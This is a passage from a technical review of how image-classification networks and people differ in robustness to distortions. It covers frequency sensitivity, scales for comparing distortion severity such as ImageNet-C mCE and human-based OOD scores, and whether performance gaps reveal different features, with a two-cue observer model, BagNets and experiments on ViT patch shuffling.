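$$\mathrm{SNR}(r) = \frac{E_r(x)}{E_r(\Delta x)},$$

where $E_r$ is the average energy at that frequency, $x$ the picture, and $\Delta x$ the change that the distortion makes to it. Random noise has the same energy at every frequency, but a photograph's energy falls steeply, so noise swamps fine detail first. A network that trains on noisy pictures learns to ignore fine detail and to depend on the coarse waves.

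Fog and contrast reduction mostly alter those coarse waves. For contrast, the formula given earlier implies that

$$x' - x = (1-c)\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - x\right).$$

The change is a faded negative of the picture, so its energy, like the picture's, is mostly at low frequencies. The table gives some of Yin and colleagues' ImageNet results for ResNet-50, as percent correct averaged over five severities of each distortion. For the last two networks, a filter first removed high or low frequencies from every picture.

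| Test pictures | Standard | Noise-trained | Low-pass filter | Mild high-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 76.2 | 74.3 | 70.8 | 75.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 69.6 | 49.0 | 39.8 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 41.9 | 52.2 | 60.0 | 34.6 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 47.4 | 40.3 | 64.6 |
| Reduced contrast | 44.5 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 49.1 |

The filter results support this explanation. Removing fine detail lowers accuracy on fog and contrast, much as noise training does, and removing some of the coarse waves raises it. But the trade-off is not inevitable. AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image alterations, raised accuracy on all four distortions in the table (to 58.0, 50.7, 65.3 and 56.6 percent), even though Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast changes.

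Yin and colleagues also found a clear failure of the frequency account. They measured how much fog changes each frequency on average and generated random noise with the same spectrum. Training on this "fog noise" made a CIFAR-10 network less sensitive to low-frequency waves, as the account predicts, but its accuracy on actual fog fell at every severity, from 74.3 to 46.3 percent at the highest. Yin and colleagues suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because photographs concentrate their content in the low ones. Fog is also a smooth haze over the whole scene, unlike random noise, and an average spectrum does not capture that difference. A Fourier error map can therefore mispredict a network's robustness to a distortion even when the distortion's frequencies are known.

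### Critical-band masking

Critical-band masking, a method from hearing research, can measure frequency sensitivity in both people and networks. Experimenters add noise in one narrow band of frequencies and increase it until the observer gets only half the answers right. If a little noise is enough, they infer that the observer depends on that band.

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, tested 14 people and 76 networks with this method. They took 1,100 ImageNet photographs from the usual 16 categories, converted them to greyscale and cut their contrast to 20 percent. They used noise at four strengths and in seven frequency bands, each one octave (a doubling of frequency) wide, with centres from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image. People had unlimited time to answer.

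For each observer, the researchers fitted a bell curve to the results across bands,

$$f(x) = A\,e^{-(x-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2},$$

where $x$ is the number of the band. The observer's bandwidth is the width of the curve at half its height, $2\sigma\sqrt{\ln 4}$ octaves. For people it was 1.00 octave, and they were most sensitive at about 28 to 56 cycles per image. The networks ranged from 2.30 octaves, for a ViT, to 5.98, for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Noise that is too coarse or too fine to bother people thus disrupts networks.

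All 76 networks had a wider band than people, so the direction of the result is convincing, but the individual figures are less precise. The thresholds are coarse because the test used only four strengths of noise. The centres of the tested bands span only six octaves, so a bandwidth of 5.98 means sensitivity to nearly everything in the test. The low contrast was also difficult for the networks on its own. When the researchers skipped the usual rescaling of pixel values, only 20 of the 76 networks passed 50 percent without noise.

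Like any test that adds something to an image, masking can cause errors that removing information would not. Noise in a band that a network never uses on ordinary pictures could still trigger a wrong answer, as noise made ResNet-152 answer "bottle". Subramanian and colleagues point out that filtering bands out and masking them with noise give different results in people. A wide band measured by masking is good evidence that a network is sensitive to noise across many frequencies, but weaker evidence that it uses all of them to recognise objects.

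### What the eye has already removed

The human eye also blurs images, which complicates comparing people with networks under blur. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the *modelvshuman* pictures before showing them to a large ViT from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. They compared its answers with those people gave in the original experiments, without the extra blur. With a blur of 2.5 pixels, the model's average accuracy fell from 78 to 72 percent, matching the human average, and it more often made errors on the same pictures as people did. When the researchers optimised a filter to match human errors as closely as possible, the result was also a low-pass filter.

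They explain this with the contrast sensitivity function, which describes how faint a striped pattern can be at each frequency before people stop seeing it. For pictures shown for 200 milliseconds, this function is close to the filter that worked best. If they are right, a slight blur removes some detail that a network receives but people hardly do. A steeper loss in performance for the network would then partly reflect what each observer received rather than how it recognises objects. This explanation applies to short viewing, because people see finer detail better with more time.

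### Measuring reliance directly

Other methods try to measure how much a network uses each frequency without a list of distortions. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) apply the Fourier transform to the gradient, which measures how a tiny change in each pixel affects the network's output. The resulting sensitivities depend on the dataset, training method and architecture.

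I-ASIDE, the method of Luo and colleagues, borrows the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's winnings fairly among its members. The members here are eight frequency bands. The researchers make 256 versions of each picture, one for every combination of bands present and absent. They define $v(S)$ as the gain in the logarithm of the probability of the right label when the bands in $S$ are present, compared with none. The importance of band $i$ among $M$ bands is its average contribution:

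$$\psi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{1}{M}\binom{M-1}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

To get a single robustness score, they rescale the importances to add up to 1 and weight them by $0.75^k$, with $k = 0$ for the lowest band. They then take the absolute difference between this result and the result for a network that uses all bands equally, and divide that difference by its largest possible value.

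Across many CNNs and ViTs trained on ImageNet, the I-ASIDE score correlates with average error on a standard collection of corrupted ImageNet pictures and with how much noise, blur and adversarial attacks change a network's predictions. These correlations don't establish that the score can predict robustness, because Luo and colleagues chose the weight 0.75 to give the best correlation with it. A fair test would need networks that weren't used to choose the weight. The formula also takes an absolute value, so a network that used only the highest band would score about 0.58 out of 1, far above one that used all bands equally, even though the method treats high frequencies as the fragile ones.

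A single score also cannot predict a robustness profile. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, a shift towards low frequencies helped with noise and hurt with fog, so a network's average may not show these opposite changes. All eight of I-ASIDE's importances together might predict the profile better, but the correlations use only the summary score.

*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a more specific prediction for two VLMs from the InternVL 3 family. The researchers estimated each model's contrast sensitivity, then added noise to pictures in one frequency band at a time, with equal pixel-level distortion in every band. Accuracy dropped most when the noise was in the band where contrast sensitivity peaked. This prediction covers only band-limited noise, which is much closer to the original measurement than fog or blur would be.

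Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) provide the best test of whether frequency reliance causes robustness, in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They estimated reliance from adversarial attacks, reasoning that an attack of limited size will concentrate on the frequencies to which a network is most sensitive. They first tested seven CNNs trained to match activity in different regions of the human visual cortex, plus four control networks. Networks resisted attacks better when more of the attack's energy fell between 28 and 56 cycles per image, the band that people use (rank correlation 0.98).

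Shao and colleagues then trained new networks to rely on that band by scrambling the phases of all other frequencies in 30 or 50 percent of the training pictures. The attacks confirmed that reliance had shifted, but the networks became easier to fool, especially at 50 percent. Pushing networks towards low frequencies brought small gains at best, and networks pushed towards both bands did worse than those trained normally. The almost perfect correlation thus disappeared when the researchers changed reliance directly. This does not refute I-ASIDE, because adversarial attacks are different from fog or blur, but the evidence for I-ASIDE's score is also a correlation across networks that differ in many other ways.

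## How can different distortions be put on one scale?

A robustness profile compares a network's scores on distortions such as blur and noise, but the comparison means little unless the tests were about equally hard. The distortion settings don't guarantee this, because they use different units. In the *modelvshuman* images, blur is measured in pixels, uniform noise as a share of the range from black to white, phase scrambling in degrees and contrast in percent, and no formula converts 5 pixels of blur into an equivalent amount of noise.

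Many benchmarks number the settings of each distortion. The best known is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 distortions to ImageNet's validation images at severities 1 to 5, where severity 3 means only the third setting on a distortion's list.

*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) describes an attempt to make severity levels comparable across distortions. The researchers designed six new distortions that imitate faults in cameras and data transmission. They tuned the settings with two measures of image similarity: PSNR, which depends on the average squared difference between pixels, and SSIM, which compares local structure. At severity 5, their distortions were still often harsher than the ImageNet-C ones. The researchers conclude that severity levels are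 comparable within one type of distortion but not across types.

Averaging over severities can then make a network look more robust to one distortion than another when it is not. Suppose a network's accuracy falls from 90 to 80, 60, 30 and 10 percent over five levels of difficulty, whatever the distortion. If the blur series covers the first three levels and the noise series the last three, the network averages 77 percent on blur and 33 percent on noise. It seems much weaker on noise, but the whole difference comes from the choice of settings.

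Subtracting the human score doesn't put distortions on one scale. People and networks both do well on very mild distortions and both score near chance on very severe ones, so their scores differ mainly at middle severities. A distortion with more settings in that range will show a larger average gap. Partly for this reason, Geirhos and colleagues left the easiest setting of each series out of their 2021 benchmark scores, along with every setting on which people averaged below 20 percent accuracy.

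Another way to avoid averaging is to find the distortion strength at which accuracy falls to 50 percent. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) did this in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* by interpolating linearly between the two nearest measured points. This threshold avoids both extremes, but it is still measured in pixels for blur and in brightness for noise.

### Ceilings, floors and unequal starting points

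A test that is too easy hides differences between the systems that take it. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) shows this with simulated exam candidates. When almost nobody had a perfect score, the exam's ranking of the top fifth correlated at about 0.55 with their true ability. When a quarter of candidates had perfect scores, the correlation fell to 0.28. Switching to another scale made almost no difference, because the answers didn't contain the missing information. A test that is too hard also hides differences, because people and networks all guess and score near chance regardless of their abilities.

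Between these extremes, the results depend on how researchers express a loss. Three measures of loss are common: the absolute loss in percentage points, retained accuracy, and the change in log-odds. The log-odds of an accuracy $a$ are

$$\mathrm{logit}(a) = \ln\frac{a}{1-a},$$

the logarithm of the number of right answers per wrong one. The measures can disagree completely, as an invented example shows.

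| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on undistorted pictures | 95% | 60% |
| Accuracy on distorted pictures | 85% | 50% |
| Absolute loss | 10 points | 10 points |
| Retained accuracy | 89% | 83% |
| Change in log-odds | −1.21 | −0.41 |

Systems A and B lose the same number of accuracy points. A keeps a larger share of its original accuracy, but B has the smaller drop in log-odds, because A's errors have tripled while B's have risen by only a quarter.

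Another flaw of retained accuracy is that an untrained network that answers at random scores a perfect 1, since distortion cannot make it any worse. For this reason, *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (2020) compares retained accuracy only between networks with similar accuracy on undistorted images.

Some evidence favours log-odds, at least for comparing networks. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) plots many models' accuracy on a new test set against their accuracy on the original one. The points lie closer to a straight line on a log-odds scale than on a percentage scale, especially when the accuracies cover a wide range. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, the share of variance the line explains rises from 0.98 to 1.0 with log-odds. But those images are ordinary photographs, so the result may not carry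 over to blur or noise.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use the same regularity to correct for unequal starting points. They fit a line to 78 models with ordinary training and define effective robustness as

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test set, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ accuracy on the harder one, and $\beta$ the value that the line predicts. They found that many apparent gains in robustness were only gains in standard accuracy. The method suits comparisons between networks better than comparisons with people, because a line fitted to networks gives no reason to expect people to fall on it.

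When a distortion lowers a network's accuracy more than people's, statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of the distortion depends on who is looking. *Illustrations of interactions needed when investigating sleep*, a paper on memory research, warns that rescaling proportions of correct answers can create or remove such interactions unless the lines plotting each group's accuracy cross. Crossings are therefore safer evidence. If a network is more accurate than people on sharp photographs but less accurate on blurred ones, as often happens under strong blur, its accuracy has dropped more than theirs on any scale that preserves the order of the accuracies.

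### Dividing by a reference network

Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for difficulty by dividing a network's errors by those of AlexNet, the CNN that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. For network $f$ and distortion $c$, with error rate $E_{s,c}$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{E_{1,c}^f + \dots + E_{5,c}^f}{E_{1,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} + \dots + E_{5,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

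The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over all 15 distortions, in percent. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

The divisor strongly affects the profile. The table lists ResNet-50's corruption errors with the AlexNet error rates from *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021). The last column is their product, which is ResNet-50's own error rate.

| Distortion | AlexNet's error | ResNet-50's corruption error | ResNet-50's error |
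|---|---|---|---|
| Frosted-glass blur | 83% | 89 | 74% |
| Elastic warping | 65% | 85 | 55% |
| Gaussian noise | 89% | 80 | 71% |
| Reduced contrast | 85% | 71 | 61% |
| Changed brightness | 56% | 57 | 32% |

Elastic warping is ResNet-50's second-worst distortion by corruption error, but among the five easiest of the 15 by its raw error rate. It looks like a weakness only because corruption error is measured relative to AlexNet, which does fairly well on warping.

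Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative version, which first subtracts each network's error on undistorted pictures:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s}\bigl(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\bigr)}{\sum_{s}\bigl(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\bigr)}.$$

ResNet-50 does much better than AlexNet on mCE, with a score of 76.7, but slightly worse on relative mCE, with 105.0. Under elastic warping, for example, ResNet-50 makes fewer errors than AlexNet, but its error rate rises about 31 points from its clean level, while AlexNet's rises only 21. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness itself barely changed between the two networks and that most of the improvement in mCE came from higher overall accuracy.

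Xu and colleagues object that dividing by AlexNet's error rates replaces one arbitrary reference with another, so the scale reflects the peculiarities of a single architecture. The elastic-warping result supports their objection. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that "any baseline will do", even one that is always wrong, and *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) uses such a baseline. The mCE then becomes a plain average of error rates, which removes the dependence on AlexNet but also the adjustment for each distortion's difficulty.

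Any average also depends on which distortions it includes. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) finds that ImageNet-C gives more weight to robustness against blur than against changes in brightness, because several of its distortions are similar to one another. Three types of noise, four types of blur and pixelation make up eight of its 15 distortions.

### Human difficulty as the scale

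Xu and colleagues use people as the reference. Their OOD score measures how far a distortion pushes human accuracy below its normal level:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_{ud}}{s_{ud}}.$$

Here $\bar{l}_d$ is the participants' average log-odds on distorted pictures, $\bar{l}_{ud}$ is their average on undistorted ones, and $s_{ud}$ is the standard deviation on undistorted ones. Log-odds are used because accuracies near 100 percent bunch up at the upper limit, while the log-odds roughly follow a bell curve.

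The reference consists of 28 values, from four people in each of seven undistorted conditions. Its mean is 2.14, equivalent to about 89.5 percent correct, and its standard deviation is 0.28. If every participant scores 70 percent under some distortion, then

$$\Delta = \frac{0.85 - 2.14}{0.28} \approx -4.6.$$

If they all score 40 percent, the log-odds are −0.41 and Δ is about −9.1. Pure guessing gives a Δ of about −17.3. Average accuracy alone does not determine Δ. If two people score 90 percent and two score 50, the average is again 70, but Δ is only −3.7.

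Xu and colleagues computed the score for 65 distorted conditions and fitted a mixture of bell curves to the results. Two statistical criteria that penalise needless complexity both chose four curves, which became four regimes:

- *reference*: undistorted pictures and very mild distortions
- *near-OOD*: a moderate loss of accuracy
- *far-OOD*: a spread-out zone in which accuracy falls at different rates for different distortions
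- *extreme-OOD*: people do no better than chance

The last regime contains 11 conditions, including 1 percent contrast and a 40-pixel blur. Xu and colleagues exclude them because errors made by guessing cannot show whether models fail as people do, and they analyse error patterns separately in the near and far regimes. Geirhos and colleagues used a stricter 20 percent cut-off in 2021. It removes 20 of the 65 conditions, including these 11, so the far regime presumably contains pictures that people mostly failed to recognise.

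Xu and colleagues' example of matched difficulty is version I of the eidolon distortion at reach 8, a high-pass filter at 1 pixel and a low-pass filter at 5 pixels. The three look nothing alike but lower human accuracy by similar amounts. Each is also the fourth of eight settings in its series, so counting positions would have matched them too. The score is more useful at later settings. At the sixth, people recognise blurred pictures well above chance but do not reliably beat chance on version II of the eidolon distortion.

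### Testing the human scale

The unit of the scale, 0.28, is less solid than it looks. In four of the seven undistorted conditions each person saw only about 160 pictures. If someone's true accuracy is 89.5 percent, the log-odds of their score on 160 pictures will vary by chance with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{160 \times 0.895 \times 0.105}} \approx 0.26,$$

which is nearly the whole 0.28. The other three conditions had more pictures, and allowing for that, chance explains very roughly 60 percent of the variance. With many more pictures per person, the unit would shrink to about 0.18, and a score of 70 percent would move from −4.6 to about −7.4 with no change in the images or the people. The order of the conditions would stay the same, because the formula shifts and stretches all of them equally. But a Δ of −5 in this dataset need not match a Δ of −5 in another.

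Each distorted condition usually has only four participants, so one unusual person can noticeably shift the average. Four people can be enough to show that a distortion harms recognition, but a significance test on so few gives little information about the size of the harm. In Xu and colleagues' comparison of each condition with the reference, 39 of the 65 conditions share the same p-value, the one the test gives when all four participants fall below all 28 reference values.

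The reference doesn't suit every series either. Even uniform noise of zero width differs significantly from it, presumably because that whole series has reduced contrast. The four regimes may also partly reflect the severities experimenters picked years earlier, since a cluster can form wherever they chose many similar settings. Xu and colleagues suspect that the far regime is diffuse because few conditions fall there.

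A more basic limit is that Δ measures how badly people do but not why. A distortion can destroy the information in a picture or leave it in a form that people handle poorly. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 that networks trained on a distortion consistently beat people on it, so the pictures must have contained information that people could not use, at least in a 200-millisecond glance. Xu and colleagues describe extreme-OOD images as lacking enough information for recognition, but the human data show only that people could not recognise them under those conditions. A scale built on the longer viewing times that Li and colleagues allowed for LAION-C might order the distortions differently.

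Matching distortions by human difficulty also makes the human profile flat by construction. Suppose people and a network both score 60 percent under blur, but on high-pass images matched for human difficulty, people again score 60 percent and the network scores higher. The network then appears especially good at using fine detail, but the cause could equally be a human weakness, such as trouble seeing very faint edges.

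### A scale based on the image

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, measure severity from the picture instead. They use Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), a formula that estimates how much of an image's visible information survives a change, and define the degree of damage as

$$\Delta_v = \max(0,\ 1 - \mathrm{VIF}).$$

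It runs from 0 for an intact picture to 1 for a ruined one. They apply a distortion at randomly chosen strengths, fit a smooth falling curve $s(v)$ to accuracy at each level of damage, and take the area under it:

$$\hat{R} = \int_0^1 s(v)\,dv.$$

This gives every level of damage the same weight, however many test pictures happen to fall there.

ImageNet-C covers this range unevenly. Shen and colleagues divided the scale into 40 steps and found that ImageNet-C's Gaussian-blur pictures cover only 56 percent of the steps, and its motion-blur pictures 33 percent. Almost none of its Gaussian-noise pictures have damage below 0.5. These gaps affect how models rank. Of two ResNet-50s trained with stylised pictures, one was more accurate on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, but the other had the larger area under its curve.

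Shen and colleagues collected about 70,000 answers on distorted pictures from 7,718 online participants, covering 14 distortions. They compare each network with people in two ways. If $A^h$ and $A^m$ are the areas under the human and model curves, $A^{h>m}$ the area by which people lead and $A^{m>h}$ the area by which the model leads, then

$$\mathrm{HMRI} = 1 - \frac{A^{h>m}}{A^h}, \qquad \mathrm{MRSI} = \frac{A^{m>h}}{A^m}.$$

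An HMRI of 1 means that people don't outperform the model at any severity, and an MRSI above 0 means that the model outperforms people at some severity. Using two separate indices prevents a lead at one severity from cancelling a deficit at another. On Gaussian noise, none of the 21 networks reached an HMRI of 1, but the best three outperformed people once the damage exceeded 0.85.

The large number of participants makes the human averages less dependent on individuals than Xu and colleagues' are, but allows less control over screens and viewing distance. The image-based scale is also partly arbitrary, because equal steps of VIF need not be equal steps in anything else, and another formula for image quality would give a different area. Human accuracy stays high until some level of damage and then drops quickly. That level varies between distortions, so equal damage does not mean equal difficulty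 for people. The method also works only for changes to pixel values, not for rotation or other geometric distortions.

Some distortions in the data are already matched in difficulty for people. Human accuracy fell along statistically indistinguishable curves for four kinds of noise (shot, impulse, Gaussian and uniform), and the same was true among five kinds of blur. At damage above 0.8, networks did better on uniform noise than on Gaussian noise, although people were about equally accurate on both. A difference in difficulty for people therefore cannot explain the networks' uneven results.

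## When does a gap between a network and people show that they use different features?

Even when two distortions are equally hard for people, networks often perform much better on one than on the other. Xu and colleagues' rule is that a network impaired more than people by a distortion relies more on whatever the distortion disrupts, while a network impaired less uses something that people neglect. An imaginary observer simple enough to analyze by hand shows when greater sensitivity to a distortion does indicate greater reliance on what it disrupts.

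### An observer with two cues

Suppose the observer has to sort pictures into cats and elephants, with equal numbers of each. Shape and texture each supply a number, which averages +1 for cats and −1 for elephants. The numbers vary independently from picture to picture along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the categories lie 2 standard deviations apart on each cue. The observer weights the numbers, adds them up and answers "cat" if the sum is positive:

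$$y = w_s x_s + w_t x_t, \qquad w_s^2 + w_t^2 = 1.$$

Fixing the length of the weights keeps the standard deviation of $y$ at 1 and changes no answers, because doubling both weights would never flip the sign of the sum. Psychologists call the distance between the two categories' averages, in standard deviations, $d'$. Here

$$d' = 2(w_s + w_t), \qquad \text{accuracy} = \Phi(d'/2),$$

where $\Phi(v)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $v$.

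Observer A gives shape a weight of 0.8 and texture 0.6, and observer B gives shape 0.6 and texture 0.8. Both score $\Phi(1.4)$, or 91.9 percent, on undistorted pictures, so their accuracy there doesn't distinguish them. If a distortion removes the texture signal, so that the texture number averages zero for both cats and elephants but still varies at random, A's accuracy falls to $\Phi(0.8)$, or 78.8 percent, and B's to $\Phi(0.6)$, or 72.6 percent. B relies more on texture and so loses more accuracy, as the rule predicts.

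Observer C has A's weights, but distorted pictures look strange to C, and the strangeness adds random noise with a variance of 0.78 to the sum. With the texture gone, C scores

$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.8}{\sqrt{1 + 0.78}}\right) = 72.6\%,$$

the same as B. If A stands for people and C for a network, the rule wrongly concludes that the network relies more on texture than people do. A distortion that removes shape instead separates the three.

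| Observer | Shape weight | Texture weight | Undistorted | Texture removed | Shape removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 91.9% | 78.8% | 72.6% |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 91.9% | 72.6% | 78.8% |
| C (A's weights, plus noise) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 91.9% | 72.6% | 67.4% |

B trails A on one distortion and leads on the other, while C trails A on both. A crossing therefore points to different weights, and a deficit everywhere points to a general weakness with distorted pictures. The comparison becomes more exact after converting each accuracy back to its position $z$ on the bell curve. If both distortions add the same noise, it divides both positions by the same number and cancels from their ratio:

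$$\frac{z_{\text{texture removed}}}{z_{\text{shape removed}}} = \frac{w_s}{w_t}.$$

The ratio is 1.33 for A and C, and 0.75 for B.

### Where the two-cue test breaks down

The ratio depends on both distortions disturbing the observer equally. Suppose removing texture adds noise with a variance of 2.16 and removing shape adds none. An observer with A's weights then scores 67.4 percent without texture and 72.6 percent without shape. An observer with B's weights and C's milder noise under both distortions gets the same two scores. These two observers weight the cues in opposite ways, yet they get the same scores on all three tests, including the one with undistorted pictures.

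Unequal disturbance is probably common in practice. For example, Geirhos and colleagues' ResNet-50 learned to handle one kind of noise but failed on another much like it. Blacking out patches of an image may disturb CNNs in a similar way. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021), Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues divided each ImageNet photograph into 196 square patches and blacked out a random half. DeiT-S, a ViT with 22 million weights, still got 70 percent right. ResNet-50, which is about the same size, got 0.1 percent, which is chance with 1,000 categories.

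The black squares left half of each photograph visible, so missing information can hardly explain why ResNet-50 fell to chance accuracy. The squares lined up with the patches into which DeiT-S divides an image, so each patch was either intact or entirely black, while ResNet-50's small filters slid over hundreds of artificial edges. DeiT models also train on heavily altered images, which may have helped. Since the grid suited DeiT-S's architecture, the gap between the networks shows little about which parts of an object either one uses.

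One cue can also replace another. An observer who judges by texture alone, and turns to shape only when there is no texture, would score $\Phi(1)$, or 84.1 percent, both on undistorted pictures and after texture removal. This observer relies entirely on texture for undistorted pictures but loses nothing when texture is removed, whereas A, with a texture weight of only 0.6, loses 13 points. If people have such a backup and a network doesn't, the network will look more dependent on texture even if it gives texture less weight. Xu and colleagues suggest a related problem, which is that CNNs may agree with people on mildly degraded pictures because texture and shape usually indicate the same answer, so different strategies give the same result.

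Finally, the distortion may push the observer towards one answer, as noise pushed ResNet-152 towards "bottle". Take A without texture and add a constant 0.8 to the sum, in favour of "cat". A now gets 94.5 percent of cats right but only 50 percent of elephants, an average of 72.3 percent, almost the same as B. This error is easier to detect than the others. If $H$ is the share of cats that the observer calls cats and $F$ the share of elephants that the observer calls cats, then

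$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F) = 1.6 - 0 = 1.6,$$

which is A's true value without texture. Overall accuracy alone would not allow this correction. With 16 categories it takes a fuller record of which answers the network gave to which pictures.

### Why a network might cope better than people

The other half of the rule is harder to defend, because a network can do better than people on distorted pictures without using any feature that people ignore. In the two-cue model, there are three ways to raise A's accuracy without texture from 78.8 percent to 84.1 percent.

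| Change to observer A | Undistorted | Texture removed |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a third cue, weight 0.2, that people ignore | 94.1% | 84.1% |
| Measures shape more precisely (categories 2.5 standard deviations apart) | 94.5% | 84.1% |
| Has learned to disregard texture when it carries no signal | 91.9% | 84.1% |

Only the third cue is a new feature. More precise measurement means better use of the same feature, and the observer in the last row has only had practice with pictures that lack texture. Training a network on distorted images can have a similar effect, and it can raise the network's accuracy on a distortion above that of people.

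There is nevertheless good evidence that networks can succeed with information that people would find hard to use. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built networks called BagNets that cannot use how the parts of a picture fit together. BagNets are ResNet-50s in which most of the filters that cover neighbouring pixels are reduced to a single pixel. Each unit in the last layer therefore responds to a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, in a picture 224 pixels wide. A BagNet scores every patch for every category, averages the scores over the picture and picks the category with the highest average, so moving the patches around would not change the answer.

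With 33-pixel patches, the correct label was among the network's top five guesses for 87.6 percent of ImageNet photographs. With 17-pixel patches the figure was 80.5 percent, level with AlexNet. Some of the useful patches were not part of the object. The network often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people like to be photographed holding their catch.

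BagNets show that small unordered features are enough for ImageNet, but an ordinary CNN may still use something else. To look for similarities between the two, Brendel and Bethge blacked out the hundred 8-pixel squares that contributed most to a BagNet's prediction, about an eighth of the picture, and measured how far other networks' confidence fell. ResNet-50's average probability for its leading answer dropped to between 0.26 and 0.29, depending on the BagNet. It dropped only to between 0.38 and 0.55 when they chose the squares with four standard methods that inspect ResNet-50 itself. The two kinds of network thus depend on many of the same regions.

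In a BagNet, distant parts of a picture don't interact, so masking several well-separated patches together changes the score by exactly the sum of the changes from masking each one alone. VGG-16 came close to this when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart, but deeper networks deviated more, so BagNets are a better stand-in for VGG-16 than for ResNet-152.

The most direct comparison with people uses "texturised" photographs, which keep local patterns but scatter them across the picture. VGG-16's top-five accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 percent on these images. Brendel and Bethge write that the scrambling makes the task much harder for people, but they give no human scores. The scrambling method also favours VGG-16, because it preserves statistics of a network's hidden-layer activity. It doesn't work for ResNets and DenseNets, and the reasons are not fully understood. The result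 is therefore good evidence about VGG-16 but weak evidence about CNNs in general.

### Shuffled patches in ViTs

ViTs also resist a different kind of scrambling. When Naseer and colleagues cut photographs into tiles and shuffled them, DeiT models kept more of their accuracy than comparable CNNs. The models probably didn't depend on the codes they learn for each position in the picture to recover the original layout, because a ViT trained without position codes coped even better with shuffling. Naseer and colleagues conclude that ViTs owe their robustness to flexible attention, which lets every patch draw on any other according to its content. They reject texture bias as an explanation, partly because their ViTs preferred shape more often than similar-sized CNNs in the cue-conflict test.

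The data also fit a simpler explanation, that much of the resilience may come from the match between the distortion and the architecture. Accuracy peaked when the tiles matched the patches the model had trained on, because shuffling then moved whole patches without cutting any up. The model's weak use of position is still a real difference from people if people depend on layout, but the study didn't test any people.

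In *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) went further by training a ViT only on scrambled pictures. They scrambled pictures by shuffling the patches, rotating each patch independently by a multiple of 90 degrees, or filling the centre with patches from the border. Ordinary ViTs recognised all three kinds far above chance. The ViT trained only on shuffled pictures scored 79.1 percent on normal ImageNet photographs, about 5 points below a normally trained ViT. On ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons, paintings and other renditions of the same categories, it scored 17 points lower than the normal ViT, a gap close to half of the normal ViT's accuracy.

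Qin and colleagues conclude that ViTs rely heavily on features that are useful for photographs but fail on other images. The training experiment supports the idea that such features exist and are enough for classifying photographs. It is less certain that ordinary ViTs depend on them. In another experiment, Qin and colleagues trained a ViT to spread its probability evenly over all categories when given a picture with rotated patches, which discouraged it from using the features that survive the rotation. Accuracy rose from 77.6 to 78.2 percent on ImageNet, from 50.8 to 52.4 percent on ImageNet-C and from 20.3 to 21.4 percent on ImageNet-R. The gains are consistent but small, so either the features account for little of the network's weakness or the extra training removed only part of its reliance on them.

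The claim that people cannot recognise these pictures also needs human data, and Qin and colleagues report none. Whether people can recognise them depends heavily on the size of the tiles. Burgert and colleagues' participants coped with a six-by-six grid of shuffled tiles better than the ResNet-50s did. Recognising pictures with large shuffled tiles is therefore no evidence that a network uses a feature people ignore, and the claim remains untested here for small tiles.

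### Machines against people on extreme scrambling

Malik, Crowder and Mingolla (2023), in *Extreme image transformations affect humans and machines differently*, tested both people and networks on pictures from Imagenette, a set of ten unrelated ImageNet categories. They scrambled the pictures in seven ways, some of them at several strengths. Thirty-two people each classified the same 102 pictures, three per condition, at their own pace. The networks were ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and VOneResNet-50, a CNN whose first stage imitates the primary visual cortex.

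People made no mistakes on intact pictures or on pictures in which each pixel had a 50 percent chance of moving to a random place. They still did better than the networks when that chance was 80 percent. When every pixel moved, people were guessing, but ResNet-50 got 47.5 percent right, where chance was 10 percent. The networks also did much better than people when every pixel moved within its own square of a grid.

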